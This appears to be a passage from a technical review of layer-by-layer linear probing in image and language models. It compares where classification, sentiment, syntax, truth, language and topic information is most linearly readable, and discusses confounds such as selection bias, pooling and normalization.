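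*Perception Encoder* (2025), by Bolya and colleagues at Meta, reports a similar pattern in a contrastive model, trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors and other pairs dissimilar ones. This objective alone produced strong representations for classification, answering questions about documents, and spatial tasks such as detecting objects and estimating depth, but the best ones were in the intermediate layers. Captions rarely include an object's exact position or distance, so the training does little to make that information easy to read from the final layers.

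The Perception Encoder models also set a record of 66.0 on COCO, a standard test of object detection. That score reflects the whole system, including its training data and the parts added for detection, so it doesn't measure how much the choice of layer contributed.

A network may also be given images of familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025), by Uselis and Oh, proposes handling such shifted data by freezing a pretrained ResNet or vision transformer and training a linear classifier on one of its intermediate layers. The method excludes the layers nearest the output, so that any benefit is distinct from that of retraining the last layer. Unlike an ordinary probe, which is used to examine what a layer contains, this classifier replaces the later layers.

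### Fifteen models and eight locations per block

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* that earlier results on image transformers seem to conflict. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found that intermediate layers helped in models that generate images piece by piece, but that the final layer was best in others, such as ViT and DINOv2. But Bolya and colleagues found the best representations in the intermediate layers of contrastive models, and Uselis and Oh found a similar advantage for intermediate layers in ViT, particularly when the data had shifted.

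To settle the question, Odonnat and colleagues tested 15 image models with 22 million to 7 billion parameters on 18 classification datasets, using nearly 90,000 probes. They also studied nine language models. The image models belong to four families:

| Family | How the models learned |
|---|---|
| ViT | From labelled images |
| DINOv2 and DINOv3 (two families) | From images without labels |
| AIMv2 | By generating image patches and text in sequence |

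Odonnat and colleagues also probed the output of each of the eight operations inside each transformer block. A block updates the residual stream, a running vector for each token, in two steps. The first normalises the vectors, mixes information between tokens through attention, and adds the result to the stream. The second normalises the vectors again, expands them into more dimensions with a linear map, applies an activation function, maps them back to their original size, and adds the result to the stream.

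At each location, they averaged the image patch vectors and left out special tokens. This makes the models comparable but may put the final layer of some models at a disadvantage. A supervised ViT normally classifies from a special token, so its training doesn't directly require the patch average to be informative.

The baseline was the residual stream after the last block. Odonnat and colleagues measured how much accuracy improved when they chose the best layer, the best location within the last block, or the best combination of the two. They chose using the test results, so the gains are upper limits. A model with 24 blocks has 192 locations, and some will score slightly better than others by luck.

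The best combination of layer and location within a block improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. Using an earlier layer accounted for only part of this gain. Choosing another location within the last block generally helped more than changing layers within the residual stream. The output of the activation function was the best location in 64.8% of the 270 pairings of model and dataset, compared with 5.9% for the residual stream.

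The activation function's output usually has more dimensions than the residual stream, which by Cover's count makes points easier to separate. This advantage may have nothing to do with learning. The expansion just before the activation function produces an equally wide output, but it is linear, so it can't make the points any more linearly separable.

Odonnat and colleagues found that the best depth varied, but the final layer was best more often than any other. The next table shows gains over the baseline, in percentage points, for the 307-million-parameter version of each family. The first number in each cell is the gain from using the activation function's output in the last block, and the second is the gain at the best location in the whole model. Sketch contains drawings of objects, and Quickdraw contains very rough ones.

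| Model | CIFAR-10 | Sketch | Quickdraw | Average of 18 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.8, 1.2 | 3.4, 7.3 | 0.8, 4.1 | 2.3, 4.4 |
| DINOv2 | 0.1, 0.1 | 2.8, 2.8 | 3.5, 8.4 | 1.3, 2.4 |
| DINOv3 | 0.1, 0.1 | 1.4, 1.4 | 2.3, 7.0 | 0.4, 1.7 |
| AIMv2 | 0.1, 0.3 | 1.0, 1.0 | 2.0, 6.9 | 0.7, 1.8 |

On Sketch, three of the four models did as well in the last block as anywhere else. On Quickdraw, the last block provided less than half of the possible gain in every model, and intermediate layers did better. This included DINOv3, although the DINOv3 paper had reported that classification accuracy increases smoothly towards the final layers.

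These losses are much smaller than those of the small networks. DINOv2 averaged 78.0% accuracy at the baseline and 80.4% at the best locations, so the baseline kept 97% of the best accuracy. That helps reconcile the results with those of Harun and colleagues, who found no tunnel in most large ImageNet networks. They counted a network as having no tunnel if it kept at least 95% of its best accuracy, so a consistent loss of one or two points wouldn't have counted as a tunnel.

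### Harder transfer and corrupted images

The gain from choosing the best location was larger on harder datasets. Odonnat and colleagues define a dataset's transfer difficulty as the baseline's average error over all 15 models. The Spearman correlation between difficulty and gain was 0.87, where 1 would mean that ranking the datasets by difficulty gives the same order as ranking them by gain.

Some of this correlation follows from the definitions. A baseline accuracy of 99% can rise by at most one point, while a baseline of 60% can rise by 40. Expressing the gain as a share of the baseline's error removes this limit. In DINOv2, the best location removed roughly 10% of the error on CIFAR-10 (0.1 of 1.0 points), 11% on Sketch (2.8 of 26.1) and 21% on Quickdraw (8.4 of 40.4). By this measure, Quickdraw still gains more than the other two, but Sketch gains about as much as CIFAR-10. The correlation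 also concerns the best combination of layer and location, so it doesn't show by itself that harder datasets favour earlier layers.

An experiment with corrupted images gives better evidence about depth. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested them on versions with blur, noise, snow or altered contrast, at three levels of severity. As the corruption increased, the gain from the best location grew and the best layer moved earlier. The classes and training images stayed the same, and the limit on the size of the gain can't explain a change in the best depth. Perhaps the later layers combine features in ways that work only for clear images, so errors from the corruption accumulate with depth.

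Models pretrained on more data had smaller gains. Using the best locations could reduce error by 15.7% for ViT, which had seen the least data, 12.1% for DINOv2, 10.8% for AIMv2 and 7.6% for DINOv3, which had seen the most. The number of parameters had no significant effect. The smaller gains fit Harun and colleagues' view that diverse training weakens the tunnel, because a model that has seen more images is more likely to have seen something like the new data. But the four families also differ in architecture, training objective and data quality, so Odonnat and colleagues call their findings "observational, not causal".

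### Fine-tuning on the target data

Comparing one model with itself avoids most of these differences. Odonnat and colleagues probed every layer of a pretrained model, fine-tuned it on the target data, and probed it again. When the target data differed greatly from the pretraining data, probe accuracy before fine-tuning peaked in the intermediate layers and then fell. After fine-tuning, it rose steadily towards the final layers.

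The architecture and the original pretraining were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the change on its own. A transformer's last layers don't have to be worse for classification than its middle layers, and they improve when the model trains on the task that the probe measures. The networks in Alain and Bengio's experiments were already trained that way. Fine-tuning improves the last layers most directly because the new classifier takes the final representation as input.

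Fine-tuning changes both the images and the objective, so the experiment doesn't show which change straightened the curve. Training the model further on the target images with its original objective would help separate their effects. Probing the fine-tuned model on a third, unrelated dataset would also be useful. If fine-tuning only adapts the last layers to the new task, accuracy on the third dataset should still peak in the middle layers, perhaps even earlier than before.

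## Layer comparisons on text benchmarks for language models

Most language models learn to predict tokens, and researchers also use their representations for other tasks, such as sorting reviews or finding duplicate questions. Comparing layers on these tasks requires one vector per text, but each layer produces one per token.

### From many tokens to one vector

The two common ways to pool the token vectors into one are to take the last token's vector or to average them all. Taking the last one makes sense for a model that processes text from left to right, because each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "The food was cold but I loved it", only the last vector depends on the whole sentence. In the final layer, however, the model uses that vector mainly to predict what comes after the sentence, which may have little to do with whether the review is favourable.

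Averaging uses every token, including early ones that lack most of the context. For a linear probe with weights w and constant b, averaging the vectors h₁ to h_T gives the same result as scoring each token separately and averaging the scores:

w·(h₁ + … + h_T)/T + b = [(w·h₁ + b) + … + (w·h_T + b)]/T.

When a probe averages scores across tokens, many weak signals can outweigh one decisive token. Suppose positive scores mean a favourable review. If 19 tokens score 0.6 and one scores −10, the average is 0.07, and the probe classifies the review as favourable. A later layer could help by spreading the decisive token's meaning to the tokens after it.

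The choice of pooling can change a layer-by-layer curve considerably, as it did in He and Su's measurements of BERT.

### Tasks that use distances

An embedding is a vector that represents a whole text. Embedding benchmarks test how useful these vectors are without further training of the model. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). Only ten train a linear classifier. The rest use distances between embeddings or their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them).

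| Type of task | Number | How MTEB uses the embeddings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 10 | Trains a logistic regression on labelled texts | Accuracy on other texts |
| Clustering | 6 | Groups nearby texts without seeing the labels | Agreement between the groups and the labels |
| Pair classification | 3 | Judges from their similarity whether two texts match | Average precision |
| Reranking | 4 | Sorts candidate texts by similarity to a query | Mean average precision |
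| Sentence similarity | 9 | Measures the similarity of two sentences | Correlation with human ratings |

Logistic regression is the two-class form of the linear probe in the first section, and it extends to more classes in the same way. Only the classification tasks measure something close to linear separability, and the other 22 tasks can give very different results.

Suppose a layer represents two favourable reviews as (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and two unfavourable ones as (−1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). The two favourable reviews have a cosine similarity of 0.98, and each has a similarity of −0.98 to the unfavourable review with the same second coordinate. If the next layer multiplies the second coordinate by 100, these two values swap, and each review is now most similar to one of the opposite class. A boundary at zero on the first coordinate still separates the two classes perfectly.

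A layer can therefore do badly on most of MTEB without making the classes any less separable. This could easily happen in a language model's last layers if they amplify directions that help predict the next token but are unrelated to the similarity of two texts.

### BERT, Pythia and Mamba

Skean and colleagues tested every layer of several kinds of language model, with tens of millions to billions of parameters. They concentrate on three designs:

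- BERT lets every token use the whole text, and it learned by filling in missing words.
- Pythia is a transformer that reads from left to right and predicts the next token. They also tested Llama 3, a newer model of this kind.
- Mamba also predicts the next token but has no attention. It carries information forward in a running state that it updates at each token.

They also included LLM2Vec models, which are left-to-right models that other researchers have modified to let every token use the whole text.

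Skean and colleagues found that at least one intermediate layer outperformed the last layer on nearly every task. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model. This held for all the model designs they tested, so the advantage of intermediate layers does not depend on attention or on processing text from left to right.

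They attribute the peak in the middle layers mainly to left-to-right prediction, which they link to a compression of the representations halfway through Pythia. This explanation is harder to accept in full because BERT shows little of this compression, yet its intermediate layers also beat its last one.

Their evidence for the explanation comes partly from image models. AIM, which predicts the pieces of an image in sequence, did best in its intermediate layers. BEiT and MAE, which fill in missing pieces much as BERT fills in missing words, improved up to the last layer. But Skean and colleagues scored the image models only on ImageNet classification, whereas more than two thirds of the text tasks use distances. This difference in scoring could explain the contrast between BERT and its image counterparts.

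The same problem affects the headline result. The average over all 32 tasks could rise by 16 points without any improvement in classification if the other 22 tasks rose by about 23 points each, and by 2 points if they rose by only about 3. The averages therefore show that intermediate layers make better general-purpose embeddings, but not how much of the advantage is in linear separability. The preprint also doesn't specify how Skean and colleagues pooled the tokens for the benchmark.

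*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 brain-imaging studies, reports that language models' middle layers also have an advantage in predicting brain activity. Most of the studies fit a linear map from the model's representations to the recordings.

### Choosing the best layer after the fact

Comparing the last layer with the best of all the other layers unfairly favors the others, because of selection bias. Each score depends partly on luck in which texts are in the test, and the highest of many scores is likely to be one of the luckiest.

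If a model had 24 equally good layers and luck alone determined which scored highest on each task, the last layer would be best on only one task in 24. Some earlier layer would beat it on about 31 of 32 tasks. We should therefore expect an earlier layer to beat the last one on nearly every task, even if depth made no difference.

The size of the improvement is better evidence. If the 24 scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest will beat the last layer by about 1.9 points on average. Choosing the best layer separately for each task and averaging the improvements still gives about 1.9 points. Choosing one layer for the whole benchmark reduces the bias to about 0.3 points, because averaging over 32 tasks cancels most of the error. In practice both biases should be smaller, since neighbouring layers are similar and researchers test them all on the same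 texts.

On these assumptions, if the researchers chose the layers task by task, selection bias could account for much of a 2-point improvement, but not much of a 16-point one. It also can't explain why the best layers were so often near the middle, because layers chosen by pure luck would be spread evenly over the network's depth.

The standard remedy is to choose the layer on one set of labelled texts and report its score on another. Choosing the layer without labels also avoids the bias. In slides for a conference talk, also titled *Layer by Layer*, Skean (2025) recommends trying layers between 20% and 70% of the depth and using prompt entropy to look for the best ones. Prompt entropy measures how widely the tokens of a text are spread and needs no labels.

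Skean and colleagues found that prompt entropy and several similar measures were strongly related to the benchmark scores across the layers of Pythia. But different measures were most closely related to performance in BERT, so someone with a new model wouldn't know in advance which to trust.

### Linear classification in nine newer models

Odonnat and colleagues used only classification, which avoided the mixture of scoring methods. The language half of their study covers three sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. They used 24 tasks in 31 languages from a multilingual successor to MTEB. For each text, they averaged the vectors of all tokens except special tokens and padding. As with the image models, they probed eight locations in every block, which required over 54,000 evaluations.

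Each task trains a logistic regression on only 8 to 16 texts per class, repeats this ten times with different texts, and averages the results. Every layer can separate so few training texts. A task with two classes has at most 32, while even the smallest model has 1,152 dimensions, so by Cover's count a flat boundary can produce any labelling of texts in general position. The layers differ in how well a boundary fitted to a few examples classifies new texts. Two layers that score differently on this benchmark could still do equally well with thousands of training texts.

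The next table gives the average accuracy at the last layer of the residual stream, and then the change in percentage points at three other locations. The normalization layer is the second one in a block and rescales the residual stream just after the attention step. The last column is for the best location in the whole model, chosen using the test results.

| Model | Last layer | Residual stream at 60% depth | Normalization layer at 60% depth | Best location |
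|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5% | +0.6 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6% | +0.1 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6% | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9% | +0.8 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1% | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | +0.8 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |

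Moving back to 60% depth in the residual stream changed accuracy by −1.1 to +1.3 points, with an average gain of about 0.5. Reading the normalization layer at the same depth raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.5 points, or 2.4 on average. Depth alone therefore accounts for about a fifth of that 2.4-point gain.

Choosing a layer separately for each model works better than using the same depth for all of them. Using the best residual stream layer for each model achieved 39% of the gain at the best location, or roughly 1.1 points. But this choice used the test results, so the figure benefits from selection bias as well as from letting the layer differ between models.

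Changing the location alone doesn't help much either. In eight of the nine models, the best location in the last block gained no more than the best layer of the residual stream. Changing both location and depth gained more than the sum of their separate gains. In the image models, though, changing the location within the last block was generally more useful than changing the depth.

The rule of reading the normalization layer at 60% depth has some selection bias, because Odonnat and colleagues derived it from the same results. The best depth was around 70% in Qwen3 and near 50% in the other two families, and 60% was the average over all nine models. But the bias should be much smaller than for the last column of the table, since they chose one location for all nine models and 24 tasks. A stricter test would derive the rule from two families and apply it to the third.

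These gains are far below the 16% at the top of Skean and colleagues' range. The absence of distance tasks could explain much of the difference, but the models are also newer and mostly larger, the texts are in more languages, and the location is the same for every model. Averaging Skean and colleagues' ten classification tasks separately would show how much the type of task matters.

### What normalization changes

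The output of the normalization layer has as many dimensions as the residual stream, so it doesn't have the advantage that Cover's count gave to the wider activation function in image models. All three families use a form of normalization that turns a token's vector x into

g ⊙ x / √(average of the squared entries of x),

where g is a learned weight for each coordinate and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The division gives every token the same length before it applies g.

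This could improve the average over tokens. If one token's vector has length 100 and nine others have length 1, the long one contributes about 92% of the total length and nearly determines the average. After the division, each token contributes a tenth. The learned weights could also help by reducing coordinates that are large but uninformative.

Some of the gain may instead come from how the benchmark fits its classifier. Its logistic regression penalises large weights and stops after at most 100 steps, so unlike an ideal linear probe, it is sensitive to the scale of its inputs. If the useful coordinates are small, using them requires large weights, which the penalty discourages. For images, Odonnat and colleagues rescaled every coordinate to the same variance before fitting the classifier, but they describe no such step for text. Rescaling the coordinates at both locations would show how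 much of the normalization layer's advantage remains.

### When the last layer wins

The effect of depth is small on average but differs greatly between tasks. In the residual stream, the last layer beat the layer at 60% depth on nine of the 24 tasks when results were averaged over the nine models.

Eight of the tasks involve classifying a text's attitude as positive or negative. Scores on all eight improved at 60% depth, by 2.0 to 8.9 points and by 3.8 on average. Scores on the other 16 tasks, which include sorting news by topic, recognising sarcasm and classifying legal texts, fell by 1.1 points on average, and none rose by more than 1.3. The next table shows the change for two sentiment tasks and two topic tasks, averaged over the three models in each family.

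| Task | Qwen3 | Llama 3 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of Polish reviews | +9.9 | +8.2 | +8.7 |
| Sentiment of Bulgarian shop reviews | +8.4 | +5.8 | +4.2 |
| Category of encyclopedia entries | −6.4 | +1.8 | −1.9 |
| Topic of tweets | −9.5 | −0.4 | −4.2 |

The topic results also depend on the model. For the encyclopedia entries, the last layer was better in all three Qwen3 models and worse in all three Llama 3 models.

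Perhaps topics remain easy to read in the last layer because they help predict the next word. An article about football is likely to continue with more words about football, whatever its attitude to the teams. Odonnat and colleagues don't test this explanation, and topic and sentiment don't always differ in this way. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* reported that probe accuracy peaked in the early to middle layers for both news topics and sentiment.

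The normalization layer at 60% depth removes most of these losses. It beat the residual stream's last layer on 21 of the 24 tasks, but in only 78% of the 216 model-task pairs. The exceptions were tweet topics, Korean sarcasm and, by a small margin, Tswana news.

Training a model to produce embeddings can make its final output much more useful. On the same 24 tasks, Google's Gemini Embedding averaged 71.6%, compared with 64.2% for the normalization layer of the largest Gemma 3 model and 61.5% for that model's last layer. EmbeddingGemma, a lightweight embedding model derived from Gemma 3, reached 64.4%. The models differ in size and training data, and the comparison doesn't include the embedding models' intermediate layers, so it can't show which of their layers is best. But it fits the earlier results for image transformers, where fine-tuning also improved the last layers.

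## Where single concepts become linearly readable in language models

An average over many tasks can hide large differences between them. Odonnat and colleagues found that using an earlier layer instead of the last improved results on sentiment tasks but often worsened them on topic tasks. Probes for single concepts show that the depth at which a concept becomes readable varies widely from one concept to another.

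### Syntax, truth, space and time

Much of the early evidence came from BERT. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) found that parts of speech became predictable in earlier layers than coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing). Their probes were small neural networks, so this order may not hold for linear readability. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) used linear probes in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* and found that the middle layers of transformers generally gave the best results across a range of linguistic tasks.

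Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix B that makes the squared distance

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

between two words match the number of links between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. This worked best at about layer 7 of 12 in the smaller version of BERT and layers 15 and 16 of 24 in the larger one, and less well nearer the output. Syntax therefore has a real peak in or just after the middle, although the probe measures distances and not the separation of classes.

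Later probes tested models' knowledge of the world. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2024), Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements became linearly separable in the early to middle layers of Llama 2. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark used linear regression to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of events from Llama 2 models. The predictions improved through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off, so middle layers did about as well as later ones, but no better.

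A small lead for one layer may also be due to chance. Suppose two layers are tested on the same 2,000 texts, and exactly one of their probes is right on 100 of them. The difference in accuracy has a standard error of √100/2000, or 0.5 percentage points, so a lead of less than about one point is weak evidence that one layer is better. A real peak should exceed the last layer by more than that margin, and the layers next to it should also do well.

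### Language identity after one block

The language of a text becomes readable after a model's first block. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained probes on the last token's vector to tell English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese sentences apart in six models, then tested them on new sentences. Average accuracy was between 18% and 20% before the first block, about chance for five languages, and above 92% after it in every model.

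| Model | All five languages: after first block → last layer | Chinese: after first block → last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.8% → 99.8% | 99.5% → 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6% → 98.8% | 94.7% → 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 95.0% → 96.6% | 76.2% → 85.4% |
| OpenMath2-8B | 99.7% → 97.8% | 99.4% → 94.5% |
| OpenR1-7B | 92.8% → 97.2% | 65.0% → 88.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% → 88.4% | 96.9% → 59.2% |

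The jump at the first block probably occurs because attention in that block first lets the other words affect the last token's vector. Before that, the vector contains nothing about the rest of the sentence, and the token itself may be a full stop. A probe that averaged all the token vectors might well identify the language even before the first block.

In most of the models, accuracy then plateaus. GPT-OSS-20B is the main exception, and its decline comes almost entirely from Chinese. Its average for the other four languages rose from 92.5% to 95.7%. Chinese should be the easiest to recognise because it is written in different characters from the other languages. The low accuracy for Chinese may therefore reflect the probes being trained for only three epochs more than any loss of information.

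Kim and Lee say that accuracy exceeds 90% at all layers after the embedding layer in all models. Their results don't support this for GPT-OSS-20B, whose average over all layers was 85.5%. Leaving out the embedding layer would raise the average to only about 88%. Nonlinear probes did better in this model, by 4.5 points on average, but in the other five models the average difference was at most half a point in either direction.

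### Word identity and inflection

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) compared two properties of individual words in 25 models and six languages, the dictionary form (such as "walk" for "walked") and the inflection (such as past tense or plural). They tested each layer with a linear probe and with a small neural network with one hidden layer.

In English, the linear probe's accuracy on inflection stayed between about 90% and 100% at every depth, with no peak in the middle layers. Its accuracy on word identity started at 80% to 100% and fell with depth in every group of models, most steeply in BERT and its relative DeBERTa. The fall was largest in Turkish, from 95% to 25%.

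There are many more dictionary words than inflections, and Li and Subramani acknowledge that this could explain part of the gap between the two tasks. Rare words also cause many of the errors. But the task of identifying words is the same at every layer, so its difficulty alone can't explain why accuracy falls with depth. Training seems to contribute to the fall. In Pythia-6.9B and OLMo 2 7B, accuracy on word identity tended to decline as training continued, while accuracy on inflection was high from the earliest versions tested.

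Li and Subramani also trained control probes on random labels, as Hewitt and Liang had done. For inflection, accuracy was 40 to 60 points higher on the real labels than on the random ones. For word identity the difference was close to zero, which they take as a sign that the high early accuracy comes mostly from surface correlations. But the control is a poor test of word identity, because both tasks require the probe to recognise a word form and assign it an essentially arbitrary label. If a layer represented every word form perfectly, a probe could score near 100% on both tasks, and the difference would still be close to zero.

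The nonlinear probe was usually slightly more accurate than the linear probe on word identity, but its margin over its own control was smaller, so much of its extra accuracy probably came from memorisation.

Li and Subramani's measurements are also relevant to Skean and colleagues' explanation for the strength of middle layers, which involves a compression of the representations halfway through Pythia. Li and Subramani found a sharp compression in the middle of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, where a few directions accounted for nearly all the variance. The compression coincided with very large values in a few coordinates, up to about 8,000 in one Qwen2.5 model, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3.

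A single coordinate can have this effect. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1,000 and 999 others have a standard deviation of 1, the first accounts for 99.9% of the variance even though the others haven't changed. A linear probe can ignore the large coordinate, and inflection remained readable in the compressed layers. So this kind of compression doesn't necessarily make a concept easier or harder to read.

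### Scientific topics near the output

Texts on different topics can become easier to separate all the way to the last layers. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models abstracts of scientific papers from six fields, including physics, biology and statistics. At every layer, they used the last token's vector to fit a flat boundary between the two fields in each of the 15 pairs.

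Average accuracy rose towards the output. It was highest, or tied for highest, at the last layer in seven models, and peaked one or two layers earlier in the other four. Each model's highest average ranged from 96.7% in the smallest GPT-2 to 100% in Llama 3.1 8B and a 24B Mistral model.

Saglam and colleagues appear to have measured accuracy on the same abstracts they used to fit the boundaries, which directly tests whether the given points are separable. The models don't have enough dimensions to separate arbitrarily labeled sets of this size. The smallest pair of fields has 31,324 abstracts, while the widest model has 5,120 dimensions and, by Cover's count, a capacity of about 10,200 points. All the layers of a model have the same width, so width can't explain why accuracy rises with depth.

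A boundary that fits these abstracts may do worse on new ones, where accuracy could peak at an earlier layer. Odonnat and colleagues tested new texts and got mixed results for topics. The late rise is well supported for scientific abstracts but may not apply to topics in general.

In the Gemma and Mistral models, accuracy also rose and fell from layer to layer before reaching its peak. Gemma's layers alternate between attending to nearby tokens and attending to the whole text, and Saglam and colleagues link the higher accuracy to the layers that attend to the whole text. If a single middle layer in such a model has high accuracy, the reason may therefore be its type of attention rather than its depth.

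Masking rare words tested whether the separation depended on technical vocabulary. Most pairs of fields remained highly separable until the masking threshold reached 50% to 60%, though computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at 10%. The test used only the last layers of two models, so it can't show whether earlier layers rely more heavily on vocabulary.

Another experiment compared questions with and without an added sentence telling the model to think step by step. Representations of these two groups became separable more quickly across the layers than those of different topics. That makes sense because the model only has to detect a fixed instruction, whereas topic depends on evidence spread through the abstract.

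### How truth can become linearly readable

To recognise that "The capital of Japan is Osaka" is false, a model must combine the statement with what it has learned about Japan. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a one-layer transformer to show how the truth of a statement could become linearly readable.

When this small model reads a subject and its attribute, such as a country and its capital, it retrieves the attribute it has memorised and subtracts the one it has just read. The two cancel if the statement is true and otherwise leave a remainder, whose direction varies from statement to statement.

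Suppose the model represents true statements as (1, 0) and false ones as (1, 2) or (1, −2). No flat boundary can separate them, because the true point lies midway between the two false ones. The normalization layer then divides each vector by its length. The true point stays where it is, but the false ones move to about (0.45, 0.89) and (0.45, −0.89), and a boundary at 0.7 on the first coordinate separates them from the true point. As with the two rings in the first section, a nonlinear step turns a difference in size into a difference in position. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if the weights in their model have the structure described above, normalization makes the classes linearly separable, and they aren't separable without it.

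Representing truth helps the model predict its training data, in which a false statement is followed by another false one. In a typical experiment, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500. In larger transformers with 2, 5 and 9 layers, trained on sentences about real people and places, true and false examples were almost perfectly separable in the last hidden layer. Truth therefore doesn't necessarily become less readable before the output just because a network is short or trained on prediction.

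The mechanism by which normalization makes truth linearly readable may not extend to large models. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence of it in Pythia-6.9B, where the signal emerged gradually over many layers.

In Llama 3 8B, a linear classifier was more than 95% accurate at every middle and late layer. Accuracy was highest at layer 11 of 32, but it must have been less than five points higher there than at the last layer, so it seems to level off before the middle of the network rather than peak sharply. The test covered only statements about which languages people speak, and accuracy might vary differently across layers for other facts. Moving the representations at layer 11 in the direction from false to true tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, which suggests that the model uses this information.

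### Four concepts in Gemma-2-2B

Results can differ between studies because of the model and the probe as well as the concept. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, avoided much of this problem by testing four concepts in the same two models. For each concept, they used 5,000 examples per class and held back a fifth to measure accuracy. They used the difference between the two class means at the last token as the probe direction, and corrected it for the spread within classes when measuring accuracy.

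They selected the layer at which the average score of the positive examples rose most steeply:

| Concept | Gemma-2-2B: selected layer (of 26) and accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B: selected layer (of 16) and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of simple statements | 14, 88.2% | 1, 55.2% |
| Reasoning (several steps or one) | 15, 87.6% | 9, 76.5% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 21, 80.1% | 15, 63.0% |
| Toxicity | 22, 90.0% | 14, 90.9% |

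In Gemma, the score for truth rises most in the middle layers, and the scores for sentiment and toxicity rise most near the end. But a steep rise doesn't mean the concept has become easier to separate. If a layer doubles every coordinate, all the scores double while a linear probe's accuracy stays the same. The positive examples' average score would also rise if the layer shifted every example, positive and negative, in the same direction.

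The steepest rise in probe accuracy can be a misleading sign of where a concept becomes linearly readable. For truth in Llama-3.2-1B, it occurred at layer 1, where the probe was right only 55.2% of the time, barely better than guessing.

The accuracy results also qualify the late position of toxicity, since Palit and colleagues report that it was linearly readable from the early layers in both models. The dataset paired each toxic sentence with a polite rewording to keep the probe from relying on subject matter, but the rewordings also removed the offensive words. Two features in the first layer, one responding to insults about intelligence and the other to expletives and slurs, accounted for much of the probe's confidence. Toxicity in this dataset may therefore be largely a property of individual words, which would explain why it is readable so early.

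The reasoning probe has a similar weakness, because it could be detecting the form of the question as well as the need for reasoning. Its two classes came from different collections of questions, one requiring several facts and the other a single fact. A feature that responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual" appeared for 71 prompts from the first collection and none from the second.

Palit and colleagues selected only layers whose accuracy for the concept was within a margin of 2% to 8% of the highest. Layer 14 is therefore near the best for truth in Gemma, but its selection doesn't imply that accuracy falls in later layers.

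For sentiment, the steepest rise in the score at layer 21 is compatible with Odonnat and colleagues' finding that a layer at 60% depth usually beat the last one, because the score can rise steeply after accuracy has levelled off. The choice of tokens may also help explain the difference. Odonnat and colleagues averaged the tokens, so their probe could detect sentiment directly from the words that express it, whereas Palit and colleagues used the last token, which carries sentiment only after information from those words has reached it.

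They also showed that a concept can be readable near the output without determining the next word. At layer 22, removing about 190 features that contributed to the toxicity score but not to the predicted token cut the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted token. For truth at layer 14, the same kind of removal changed the token in 25% of cases, so truth seems more closely tied to what the model writes.

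### How often the middle is best

The next table compares the profiles. "New examples" means the researchers scored the probe on examples they hadn't used to fit it.

| Concept | Model | Where readability rises | Where it peaks or falls | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | BERT, larger version | Through the first half | Peaks at layers 15–16 of 24, then falls | New examples |
| Space and time | Llama 2 | Through the first half | Levels off | New examples |
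| Language identity | Six multilingual models | First block | Mostly level; Chinese falls in GPT-OSS-20B | New examples |
| Word identity | 19 models, in English | Readable from the start | Falls with depth | New examples, random labels |
| Inflection | 19 models, in English | Readable from the start | Level | New examples, random labels |
| Scientific topic | 11 models | Towards the output | Best in the last three layers | Rare words masked, last layer only |
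| Truth | Llama 3 8B | Before the middle | Slight peak at layer 11 of 32, then above 95% | Effect on the model's answers |
| Truth | Pythia-6.9B | Gradually, over many layers | No peak reported | None reported by layer |
| Truth | Gemma-2-2B | Score rises most at layer 14 of 26 | Near its best at layer 14 | New examples |
| Reasoning | Gemma-2-2B | Score rises most at layer 15 | Near its best at layer 15 | New examples |
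| Sentiment | Gemma-2-2B | Score rises most at layer 21 | Near its best at layer 21 | New examples |
| Toxicity | Gemma-2-2B | Early layers; score rises most at layer 22 | Near its best at layer 22 | New examples |

Of these ten concepts, only syntax has a clear peak around the middle, and that evidence comes from a model released in 2018. Odonnat and colleagues' results reasonably support adding sentiment. Truth in Llama 3 8B is borderline because its lead is small. Scientific topic and word identity clearly contradict the rule, in opposite directions.

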